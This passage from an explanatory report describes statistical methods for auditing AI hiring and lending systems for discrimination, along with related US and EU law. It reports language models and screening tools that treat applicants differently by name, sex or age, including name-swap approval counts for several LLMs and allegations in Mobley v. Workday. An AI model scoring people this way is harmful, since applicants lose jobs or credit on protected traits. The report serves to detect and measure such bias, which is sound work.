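The difference in strictness mattered more. Copyright cases, where the judges' overall strictness differed unusually widely, had a rate of only 4%. The strictest and most lenient members of a panel were out of order in 4.3% of cases in the São Paulo Appeal Court, 2.6% in the Brazilian Superior Court and 1.1% in the US Supreme Court. Choosing systems whose cutoffs are far apart should therefore reduce both ordinary cycles and those caused by drift.

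Judges on a panel influence each other, unlike AI systems run separately. In São Paulo, two judges on the same three-judge panel disagree in only 0.6% of cases, although judging by how they vote when they go first, they should disagree in at least 7%. Sigstad's checks suggest that this influence removes disagreements in both directions at about the same rate, so the shares in the table should be roughly right for judges who decide alone. The three courts also decide only questions of law. In Norwegian criminal appeals, where judges hear the evidence again, the share of disagreements out of order was 11%.

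#### Refugee judges

When Canada's Federal Court reviews a refused refugee claim, one judge decides whether the claimant has an arguable case and, if so, another judge holds a full hearing. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, used the second decision to check the first. If two judges send the same share of claimants to a hearing, but more of one judge's claimants succeed there, that judge is better at recognising strong claims.

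Norris used a statistical model of both rounds to estimate that two judges with the same approval rate would disagree on 13.2% of claimants. An equally strict colleague would refuse 58% of the claimants whom the average judge approved. Because equal approval rates mean that disagreements split evenly, 1,000 claims would produce about 66 in each direction, compared with ten in the example with 1% errors.

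Norris (2018), in *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, describes this level of disagreement as roughly halfway between perfect consistency and flipping coins. For comparison, two judges who each approved a random 14% of claims, the average approval rate, would disagree on about 24% of them. Another version of *Judicial Errors* makes fewer statistical assumptions, finds disagreement in at least 17% of appeals, and rejects monotonicity.

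Norris's evidence points to mistakes in assessing individual claims more than to differences in ideology or in how judges interpret the law. Norris also cites a 1974 experiment in which Partridge and Eldridge gave 50 judges identical hypothetical cases. The sentences varied widely, but consistently harsh or lenient judges accounted for little of the variation.

#### Why a weaker version of the condition does not help

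Economists who study the effects of judges' decisions can often tolerate these violations. *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity* (2024) shows that some common estimates remain accurate despite them. *Leniency Designs* (2025), which studies patent examiners, calls the exact condition "likely too strong" and tests a weaker one. The weaker condition requires the examiners who would grant a given patent to be more lenient, on average, than those who would refuse it. In Sigstad's three courts, the equivalent condition failed in only 11%, 9% and 4% of the cases in which judges disagreed.

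With two decision-makers, however, each of those averages covers just one decision-maker, so the weaker condition is the same as the exact one. An auditor of two AI systems needs a different way to allow for ordinary disagreement.

### A statistical test for a difference between groups

One option is to accept disagreements in both directions and check whether their direction depends on the applicant's group. The test below extends the cycle test and does not come from Deb and Renou's paper.

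For each group, the auditor counts the applicants whom only System A accepted and those whom only System B accepted.

| | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 24 | 6 | 30 | 80% |
| Women | 9 | 21 | 30 | 30% |

Both groups contain cycles. Under Deb and Renou's rules, the auditor could conclude nothing, because the model already fails for the men. But most of the disagreements among men show A as the more lenient system, while most of those among women show B as more lenient.

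If sex made no difference to the split, the best estimate of A's share would be 33 out of 60, or 55%, in both groups. The expected counts in each row would then be 16.5 and 13.5, so every actual count differs from its expected value by 7.5. The usual chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = 7.5² × (1/16.5 + 1/13.5 + 1/16.5 + 1/13.5) = 15.15.

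With one degree of freedom, the p-value is 0.0001, so if the split did not depend on sex, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one in 10,000 tables. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives 0.0002. The two shares differ by 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 72.

These calculations treat the disputed applications as independent. If one person applied for ten jobs, or one vacancy accounts for most of the disagreements, the p-value will be too small. The auditor can count each person once and compare men and women who applied for the same vacancy.

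Disagreements can also split differently for men and women without reversing direction. Suppose system A is more lenient than the other system with everyone, and 40 men but no women fall between the two cutoffs. If accidents add ten disagreements in each direction to both groups, A will be the more lenient system in 50 of the 60 disagreements about men and 10 of the 20 about women. A chi-squared test comparing these splits gives a p-value of 0.003, although neither system took sex into account.

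The auditor should therefore also test each group against an even split. In the main example, a two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of 0.001 for the men and 0.04 for the women. A reversal requires the two groups to lean in opposite directions, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the weaker result. The table provides very good evidence that the split differs by sex and moderate evidence that the order of the two systems reverses.

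### How employment gaps can produce the same table

Even a genuine reversal may not be caused by a separate cutoff for women. Suppose both systems score every CV out of 100 in the same way, except that A deducts 20 points for an employment gap and B ignores gaps. A accepts applicants who score at least 50, and B accepts those who score at least 60.

Among applicants without a gap, the systems' decisions differ only for those who score between 50 and 60, and only A accepts them. Applicants with a gap need 70 points before the deduction for A to accept them, so the decisions differ for those who score between 60 and 70, and only B accepts them.

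Gaps are more common among the women in this pool. The disputed applicants include 24 men and 9 women without a gap, and 6 men and 21 women with one.

| | Only A accepts | Only B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Men without a gap | 24 | 0 |
| Women without a gap | 9 | 0 |
| Men with a gap | 0 | 6 |
| Women with a gap | 0 | 21 |

Adding up the men's rows and the women's rows gives the table in the previous example, with the same chi-squared statistic. But each system treats a man and a woman with the same CV identically. The reversal occurs because the systems rank applicants differently, but the test requires them to share a ranking.

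Collecting more data of the same kind would only make the p-value smaller. The auditor has to compare men and women separately among applicants with employment gaps and among those without, and the difference between the sexes then disappears. The penalty for gaps may still keep many women from getting an interview, and an employer would have to justify it, but it depends on the gaps and applies to men too.

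If the separated table had shown that A accepted the six men with gaps and B refused them, the auditor would instead suspect that A penalised gaps only in women. The auditor would need more evidence to confirm this, because there were only six such men.

### Measuring each system's noise

The first safeguard is to submit each file to the same system more than once. Deb and Renou consider their test's use of actual choices, rather than the probability of each choice, a strength because, they point out, researchers can rarely observe one person facing the identical decision many times. Researchers can easily repeat a decision with a language model.

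If two runs of one system disagree on a share *d* of the files, and every file is equally prone to error, the error rate is

*e* = [1 − √(1 − 2*d*)] / 2.

Disagreement on 2% of files therefore implies an error rate of about 1%. Taking the majority of three answers would reduce that rate to 0.03%. In the example with 1,000 applications, the chance of seeing no cycle would rise from 0.01% to 93%.

Taking the majority of repeated decisions doesn't give a stable answer for an applicant whom the system accepts half the time, because each new majority is equally likely to go either way. The auditor can set such files aside and report how many there were. Disagreements between two systems are more informative when one almost always accepts the applicant and the other almost always rejects them.

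The auditor should measure the noise of both systems, because a difference in noise alone can cause a reversal. Suppose systems A and B have the same cutoffs and, without noise, would both accept 800 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. B never makes an error, but A flips 5% of its answers. Most of A's errors would then be rejections among men and acceptances among women.

| | Only A accepts | Only B accepts |
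|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 40 |
| Women | 40 | 10 |

A looks stricter with men and more lenient with women, even though its errors are random. An auditor with only one answer per applicant could easily mistake this for discrimination.

### Ruling out other explanations

The employment-gap example shows why the auditor should compare similar files. The auditor can sort the disputed applications into sets with the same vacancy, gap status and level of experience. Within each set, the auditor calculates how many men A alone would have accepted if sex made no difference, and subtracts that from the actual number. In the gap example, every difference is zero. The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard method for combining such sets, adds up the differences and compares the total with what chance would produce.

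Matching files on a feature that stands in for sex, such as attendance at a women's college, could hide the discrimination the auditor is looking for. Very narrow sets also contain few disagreements each. Sigstad's results for individual crimes suggest that many cycles will remain however the auditor sorts the files.

For similar reasons, an auditor might compare only systems built on the same model, much as *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) considers eight judges of four types and assumes a common ranking only among judges of the same type.

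To see how often the two systems reverse for reasons unrelated to sex, the auditor divides the applicants at random into placebo groups many times and repeats the test on each division. About 5% of these divisions should give a p-value below 0.05. A much higher figure would mean that the calculation is wrong, perhaps because it counts some people several times.

Random groups cannot reveal the effect of employment gaps, since gaps will be equally common in both halves. The auditor should also divide the files by ordinary differences, such as the length of the CV or the website it came through. A chi-squared statistic of 15.15 for sex is unremarkable if 12 of 40 such divisions produce a value above 15, but it deserves more attention if none does. Some ordinary features may be related to sex, so the auditor should check the proportion of women on each side of every division.

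#### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and testing each pair for sex, race and age makes 135 tests. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0004. The difference in split in the main example would still be significant, with a p-value of 0.0001 or 0.0002. The women's departure from an even split would not be, so the auditor could no longer claim to have established a reversal.

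Sigstad's data include an example of a misleading result. One standard check compares two judges within each type of case to see whether the usually stricter one is still stricter. This applies the idea of a reversal to types of case instead of sexes. For the panels that decided the most cases together in São Paulo and the US Supreme Court, the usually stricter judge appeared more lenient in 18 of 56 comparisons.

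Only one of these 18 was statistically significant. In that one, Justice Stevens, who was usually stricter than Justice Ginsburg, was more lenient than her in Fourth Amendment (search-and-seizure) cases. After Sigstad corrected for the number of comparisons, this result was no longer enough to reject monotonicity.

Another protection is to look for patterns in one half of the data and test them in the other. Sigstad used this method to avoid exaggerating differences between judges. If two judges are equally strict on drug cases, one will usually look stricter by chance in the first half, but that difference should disappear on average in the second. An auditor who notices that A seems harsh on women over 50 in one half of the record should use only the other half to test that pattern.

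### The smallest difference the test can detect

The same data also show that a test can easily miss real violations. Sigstad ran the usual checks for monotonicity after removing the record of which judges had voted on the same case. Although more than a third of the cases with disagreement contained violations, none of the checks gave sound grounds for rejecting monotonicity in either court. An auditor who finds no difference between groups should therefore state how large a difference the test would probably have detected.

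For two groups with *n* disputed applications each, the standard error of the difference between their splits is about √(0.5/*n*) when both splits are near 50%. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times that, or

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2 / √*n*.

With 30 disputed applications per group, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 37 percentage points or more, so it would often miss a difference between 60% and 40%. Detecting a ten-point difference requires about 400 disputed applications per group. To find that many, the auditor needs roughly 2,700 applicants from each group if the systems disagree on 15% of applicants, and 20,000 if they disagree on only 2%. Correcting for multiple comparisons raises these requirements further.

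A difference in the split is hard to interpret because it depends on how many applicants happen to lie near the cutoffs. If the auditor has the systems' scores, they can convert the difference into a more useful measure by planting a disparity. The auditor raises A's cutoff for women by a known amount in a copy of the data, runs the whole test on many random samples, and counts how often it detects the change. The auditor then reports the smallest increase that the test detects at least 80% of the time. For example, an audit might be able to detect an extra eight points required of women, but not an extra three.

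## What a positive or negative result shows, and what it counts for in law

Suppose System A is more lenient than System B with men but stricter with women, and this reversal remains after the checks on rankings, cutoffs and chance. The auditor then has good evidence that at least one of the systems treats men and women differently. The result does not show which system does so, which sex it disadvantages, or why.

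### Which system discriminates, and against which group

Assume for now that both systems hold the same belief about each applicant, so that only their cutoffs matter. In a reversal, A's cutoff for men is below B's and A's cutoff for women is above B's. It follows that

A's cutoff for women − A's cutoff for men > B's cutoff for women − B's cutoff for men.

The extra that A demands of women is therefore greater than the extra that B demands of them, but either amount could be zero or negative. All of these cutoffs produce the same reversal:

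| Who faces the higher standard | A, men | A, women | B, men | B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, from A only | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Men, from B only | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Women, from both systems | 40% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Men, from both systems | 60% | 50% | 70% | 40% |

Adding a third system does not settle which one is responsible, because a majority can share a fault. Suppose A's cutoff is 50% for everyone, B's is 40% for men and 60% for women, and C's is 45% for men and 65% for women. A is stricter than B and C with men and more lenient than both with women, so it reverses with each of them, while B is more lenient than C with both sexes. A looks like the odd one out, even though it is the only one that treats men and women alike. To assign responsibility, the auditor needs information from outside the record, such as proof that one of the systems applies the same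 standard to both sexes.

### Why a reversal does not separate taste from belief

Now suppose that the systems may also start from different base rates. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from the base rate by the strength of the file, and logarithms turn this multiplication into a sum. If the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], and the evidence is the logarithm of the file's strength, then

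log-odds of the belief = log-odds of the base rate + evidence.

The system accepts when its belief is above its cutoff, which happens exactly when

evidence > log-odds of the cutoff − log-odds of the base rate.

The right-hand side is a single number, the hurdle that the file has to clear. A tester can learn something about the hurdle from the decisions, but not how much of it comes from the cutoff and how much from the base rate.

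A system with a base rate of 0.3 for women and a cutoff of 0.5 sets the same hurdle for them as a system with a base rate of 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.7. The log-odds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are −0.85, 0 and 0.85, so the hurdle, which is the log-odds of the cutoff minus the log-odds of the base rate, is 0.85 in both systems. Both accept a woman only if the information in her file raises the odds by a factor of more than 7/3, or about 2.33.

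| File multiplies the odds by | Belief from a base rate of 0.3 | Decision at a cutoff of 0.5 | Belief from a base rate of 0.5 | Decision at a cutoff of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | yes | 80% | yes |
| 2.5 | 52% | yes | 71% | yes |
| 2 | 46% | no | 67% | no |
| 1 | 30% | no | 50% | no |

The two systems would make the same decision about every woman who ever applied, so a longer record would not help tell them apart. Other systems would also fit the record, because any base rate has a cutoff that produces the same hurdle. For example, a system with an assumed base rate of 60% for women and a cutoff of 78% would make these decisions too.

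A reversal can therefore come from beliefs alone. In the next table, each cell gives a base rate followed by a cutoff.

| | A, men | A, women | B, men | B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only base rates differ | 50%, 50% | 30%, 50% | 40%, 50% | 40%, 50% |
| Only cutoffs differ | 50%, 50% | 50%, 70% | 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% |
| File must multiply the odds by more than | 1 | 2.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Either way, A is more lenient with men and stricter with women. If only base rates differ, A rates women's prospects lower but applies the same cutoff to everyone. If only cutoffs differ, A doesn't rate women's prospects lower but requires more certainty before accepting a woman.

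Deb and Renou defend their assumption of common beliefs within each group by arguing that the data have not rejected it when neither group's cases contain a cycle. In the example, the assumption is false, but the data could not have rejected it because different base rates leave the ranking of the women unchanged.

Deb and Renou also consider committees whose members share all their evidence and have the same preferences but start from different priors. They state, without printing the proof, that if the state is fixed, this model allows exactly the same voting records as a model with a shared prior and different cutoffs. If the state changes, different priors can explain every record that different cutoffs can, and some others. A record might then rule out different cutoffs as the whole explanation while leaving different priors possible, but never the reverse.

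Deb and Renou's reading of a reversal as evidence of taste is still reasonable when both systems use the same base rates, even if those rates are wrong. If A and B both use 30% for women, that figure adds the same amount to both hurdles, so the difference between the hurdles depends only on the cutoffs. One model under two instructions comes closer to meeting this condition than two vendors' models do. Trying to identify the source of discrimination is also worthwhile because the vast majority of field experiments only look for its presence, as Deb and Renou note, citing a survey by Bertrand and Duflo.

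If a woman's file has to be 2.33 times as strong as a man's, the effect on her is the same whether the cause is a false base rate or a separate cutoff. The cause matters for fixing the system, because a false base rate calls for better data and a separate cutoff calls for a different setting or instruction. Records of how accepted applicants turned out can help to distinguish the two.

### What a result without a reversal leaves open

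Suppose two lenders each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women, and each sex has 40 strong files, 20 middling ones and 40 weak ones. Both lenders approve men with strong or middling files, but approve women only if their files are strong. Each lender approves 60 men and 40 women. The two lenders never disagree, so the cycle test has nothing to count.

The same thing happens with less extreme examples. If both systems add an amount *d* to the hurdle for women, the difference between their hurdles for women is

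(A's hurdle for men + *d*) − (B's hurdle for men + *d*),

which equals the difference for men. The order of the systems stays the same however large *d* is. Even a penalty that only one system applies can go unnoticed. If A and B have cutoffs of 40% and 60% for men, and B also uses 60% for women, A could raise its cutoff for women to 59% without causing a reversal.

Systems are most likely to share a penalty when they have the same base model or similar training data, so a negative result is least reassuring when the two systems compared are one model under different instructions. But separate models can also share a penalty, such as the age penalty that Bone and colleagues found. Two systems may also learn the same bias from separate data. Job applicants suing Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications, allege that it trains its AI on information about each employer's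 existing workforce. Workday disputes this, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026). If a vendor did train its AI this way, two companies with young staffs could get models that both disfavour older applicants, even if the companies had never shared any data.

A negative result also applies only to the stage and settings the auditor tested. Vecchione and colleagues call this the "thin slice" problem. They cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the review found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview.

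A test's result can depend on the system's settings, and vendors and users may choose different cutoffs. Vecchione and colleagues describe a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used 80% because that was the default. An auditor should therefore test a hiring system at the cutoff the employer uses.

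### Discrimination through proxies

A system can disadvantage a group without any information about group membership. Suppose two lenders do not know applicants' race. Both approve strong files from anywhere, but approve middling files only from outside one district. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with the same mix of files as before. Each group has 20 middling applicants, of whom 4 in group A and 16 in group B live in the district. Each lender therefore approves 56 people from group A and 44 from group B.

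The lenders agree on all 200 applicants, so there is no reversal. Comparing applicants with the same postcode and equally good files would not reveal a gap either, because the lenders treat them identically. The decisions would be the same whether the district really has a lower repayment rate among middling applicants or the lenders' models learned a pattern from old refusals.

If only one of the lenders used postcodes, a reversal could appear for the same reason as in the employment-gap example, and that lender would also have to justify using them.

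A single line of a CV can contain several proxies for protected traits. According to a 2024 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, lead plaintiff Derek Mobley's CV includes his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, an all-male, historically Black college. A model could infer his probable race, sex and age from that. Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that addresses, schools and past employers also allow good guesses about such traits.

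Bussing reports that in March 2026 the court dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not allege that the screening tools could detect those conditions. In June, however, the judge did not reject a claim that Workday's software can filter applications using "proxy indicators" of disability or illness (People of Color in Tech, 2026).

### Unequal treatment and unequal effect in law

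US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which depends on intent, from disparate impact, which depends on effect. Intent covers more than what economists call taste. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a public employer had made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, even though the generalisation was true. An employer that deliberately applied either a lower base rate or a higher cutoff to women could therefore face a disparate treatment claim.

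The difficulty of separating beliefs from cutoffs is therefore less serious for a plaintiff bringing a treatment claim than for an economist. The larger problem is that the plaintiff has to prove something about a particular defendant, and a reversal between two employers' systems does not show which employer is at fault or what anyone intended. A reversal could give the plaintiff grounds to ask for prompts, settings and emails, which might show intent.

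An impact claim requires no inference about preferences at all. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), another ruling in the Workday case, lists what a plaintiff has to show:

1. a significant disparate impact on a protected group,
2. the specific employment practice or selection criterion responsible, and
3. a causal relationship between the two.

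The three lenders in the opening example made identical decisions, so they would look the same on the first of these points despite their different reasons. Approval rates are therefore central evidence in an impact claim, even though they reveal little about a system's cutoff. The reasons matter later, when the defendant tries to justify the practice. Under Title VII, an employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

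The counts from a cycle test can help show causation. In the main example of the statistical test, A alone accepted 24 men and 9 women, and B alone accepted 6 men and 21 women. An employer that replaced B with A would have accepted 18 more men and 12 fewer women from the same pool. This calculation measures the effect of choosing A over B without assuming anything about beliefs or cutoffs. It could also help a Title VII plaintiff, who can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that served its needs with less discriminatory effect. The plaintiff would still have to show that B selects suitable staff.

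### The US federal position on disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped bringing impact claims. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using the impact theory in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing the adverse impact of hiring algorithms. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring their own impact claims under Title VII.

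The change in lending goes further because it altered a regulation. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule took effect on July 21 and expressly eliminates the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. The test had been in Regulation B since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

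The CFPB now considers its former view "not the best interpretation" of the Act, as quoted in KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*. The ban on disparate treatment remains. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the new interpretation.

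Mortgages are a partial exception because disparate-impact claims over home loans are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes. An auditor's analysis of HMDA data could therefore support such a claim. The CFPB's rule matters most for credit cards, personal loans and most car finance. It does not change state laws that recognise disparate impact.

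According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB said in its spring 2026 report to Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An instruction telling a model to be harder on one group would be direct evidence. A reversal is circumstantial evidence, so an outputs-only audit is unlikely to meet that standard by itself. Federal lending enforcement has thus moved from the claims that outputs support best to those they support least.

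### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US case on AI hiring tools is a private disparate-impact lawsuit. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

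In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Derek Mobley's disparate impact claims against Workday over race, age and disability to proceed, but found that he had not adequately alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Lin also held that a software vendor can be liable as an agent of the employers that use it. Employers cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring.

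In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. The central issue was whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40, and Lin reasoned that the same evidence could settle this for everyone, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. The cycle test would not answer that question. An auditor could use it to check another system's grades against those of Candidate Skills Match, a Workday tool that grades applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", but it would find no reversal if both systems marked older applicants down equally. Comparing grades by age would reveal that disparity.

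Workday also argued that federal age law does not allow job applicants to bring impact claims. HR Dive reports that Workday cited decisions by the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026 and refused an immediate appeal in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running record of the case. Law360 also reports a June ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data, which kept the plaintiffs from obtaining it. Outside testing matters more when a company can keep its internal tests secret.

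In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments, several of which would also be obstacles for an auditor:

- For most of the people who joined, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored them at all.
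- The three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday had to hand over do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

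The last argument is weaker than it may appear, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no answer, so individual experiences of this kind would look similar even if the software had an effect. Testing for an effect would require comparing rejection rates by age, for similar jobs, with the feature on and off. The court has not ruled on these arguments or decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The hearing on both requests is on March 9, 2027.

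### Bias audits in New York City and the EU's postponed rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A tool that selected 60% of men and 40% of women would have an impact ratio of 40/60, or 0.67, for women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low figure is not itself a violation.

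An impact ratio can reveal a penalty that two systems share, which the cycle test misses. Like any comparison of approval rates, though, it does not identify the cause. An employer cannot satisfy the law with a cycle test alone, because the audit must include impact ratios. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but notes that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised the law's enforcement. Mills also reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

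The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and Article 12 requires the systems to log events automatically. These requirements were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

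The delay does not suspend the EU's older equality directives. In employment, these prohibit indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. As with disparate impact, the claimant does not have to prove intent. The AI Act's logs could eventually provide the linked decisions that a cycle test needs. Providers have to give these logs to the authorities on request, but an outside auditor has no similar right to them.

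## Querying the system with applications that differ only in group

An auditor who can submit applications to a system can get two answers on the same file, which is impossible with a list of past decisions. The auditor submits a CV, records the answer, then submits the same CV under a different name in a new session. This is a correspondence audit with a machine in place of the employer. In the classic audit of human employers, published in 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago and found that White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. A recruiter who received the same CV twice would probably notice. A language model retains nothing from an earlier session unless the product adds memory, so the auditor can repeat the comparison as often as the budget allows.

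Common information now holds by design for everything except the name. Both answers come from the same model, given the same prompt and the same text, so differences in training data or document parsing can't explain why two names get different answers. The auditor also doesn't need a second system for comparison and knows which system is responsible for any difference.

The auditor still can't tell from this comparison whether the name affects the model's base rate or its cutoff, since either can raise the standard the file must meet. The auditor can learn more by changing other details along with the name. For example, four versions of one CV could combine a man's or a woman's name with or without an employment gap. If the gap reduces approvals more for women than for men, the model treats gaps differently by sex. Ordinary records might contain too few such cases to show this.

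### Setting up the comparison

1. Prepare base files without names, pronouns or other obvious signs of group. Many of them should be close to the cutoff, because a name rarely changes the answer on a very strong or very weak file. In one of the models that Morla and colleagues tested, 99.3% of strong hiring profiles, 50.7% of borderline ones and 0.2% of weak ones got a yes.
2. Choose several names for each group from a list that researchers have tested on people. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used 40 full names from such a list, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes.
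3. Put every name on every file.
4. Submit each version in a new session, with the employer's own prompt and settings. Use a random order that mixes the groups, so that a model update halfway through affects them all equally.
5. Submit each version more than once to measure the noise. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 base files and three runs, which would almost always detect a penalty half as large as the standard deviation between runs.
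6. Compare the answers file by file. Then add a known penalty to a copy of the data and check that the analysis finds it.

Skipping the third step can make a system look biased when it isn't. Vohra and Ravikiran made this mistake when they checked whether rewording the prompt mattered. Their schedule happened to put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96 out of 5, while the ones with White names averaged 3.39. One new wording then seemed to penalise Black names by about a third of a standard deviation, but the difference almost disappeared when they compared names on the same applications.

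The analysis can also mislead when it covers more than two groups, because the range of several random numbers tends to be wider than the difference between two. An early draft of Morla and colleagues' study divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores by the typical difference between two runs. They read the result, about 2.4, as substantial disparity, but for normally distributed noise the ratio averages 2.25 even if names have no effect on the scores. They now shuffle the group labels within each file thousands of times and count how often the groups' averages end up at least as far apart as in the real data.

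### A cycle test within one model

Deb and Renou compare separate decision-makers. An adaptation not in their paper treats one model as two decision-makers, the model when given a White name and the model when given a Black name, and treats each base file as a case.

Suppose the name shifts the hurdle by the same amount on every file, so that to get a yes, a file must multiply the odds of success by 1.5 with a White name and by 2 with a Black name. Files that multiply the odds by between 1.5 and 2 get a yes only with the White name, and no file gets a yes only with the Black name. Disagreements that all go in one direction are therefore consistent with a uniform shift in the hurdle, whether it comes from the cutoff or the base rate.

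Disagreements in both directions form a cycle, which has two possible explanations. One is noise. The other is that the effect of the name depends on the file, as when a model favours men for carpentry jobs and women for nursing jobs. One run can't tell them apart, but a second can:

| Explanation | Yes only with White name | Yes only with Black name | What a second run shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | 18 files | 0 files | The same 18 files |
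| Noise | 9 files | 9 files | Mostly different files |
| Effect that depends on the file | 9 files | 9 files | The same 18 files, each in the same direction |

The third pattern can arise even if the model assumes the same average ability for both groups. In Phelps's formula, suppose both averages are 50, and the weight on the test score is 0.8 for White names and 0.5 for Black names. For a selective job that requires an estimate of 55, a candidate needs a score of 56.25 with a White name and 60 with a Black name. For a less selective job that requires an estimate of 40, a candidate needs 37.5 with a White name and 30 with a Black name. A candidate who scores 58 therefore gets an interview for the first job only with a White name, and a candidate who scores 35 gets one for the second only with a Black name. The auditor should therefore also look at each vacancy separately.

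#### Allowing for noise

Real models have some noise, so the auditor needs a way to subtract it. Suppose a model approves a file with probability *x* under a White name and *y* under a Black name. Two runs with different names disagree with probability *x*(1 − *y*) + *y*(1 − *x*). Two runs with the same name disagree with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*) or 2*y*(1 − *y*), depending on the name. The first figure minus the average of the other two is exactly

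(*x* − *y*)².

Changing the name therefore adds disagreement equal to the square of its effect, whichever group benefits.

If a Black name never helps, *x* − *y* is between 0 and 1 on every file, so its square is no larger than *x* − *y*. The extra disagreement, averaged over all the files, then can't exceed the gap in approval rates. If the extra disagreement is larger than the gap, the name must help on some files and hurt on others.

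The auditor doubles the number of disagreements in the less common direction. If the result is clearly larger than the number of disagreements from running the same files twice under the same name, noise and a one-way shift are not enough to explain the data.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* provides suitable counts. Its researchers took 6,006 real US job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each, identical except for a Black or White name. They asked each model for a yes or no on one candidate at a time. All fourteen models disagreed with themselves in both directions, so Deb and Renou's exact test would reject a uniform shift for every one of them. Five examples show how much the counts vary:

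| Model | Yes only with White name | Yes only with Black name | Approval gap (White minus Black), percentage points | Same-name disagreement needed for noise to explain the less common direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 12.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | 3.6% |
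| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 1.6% |

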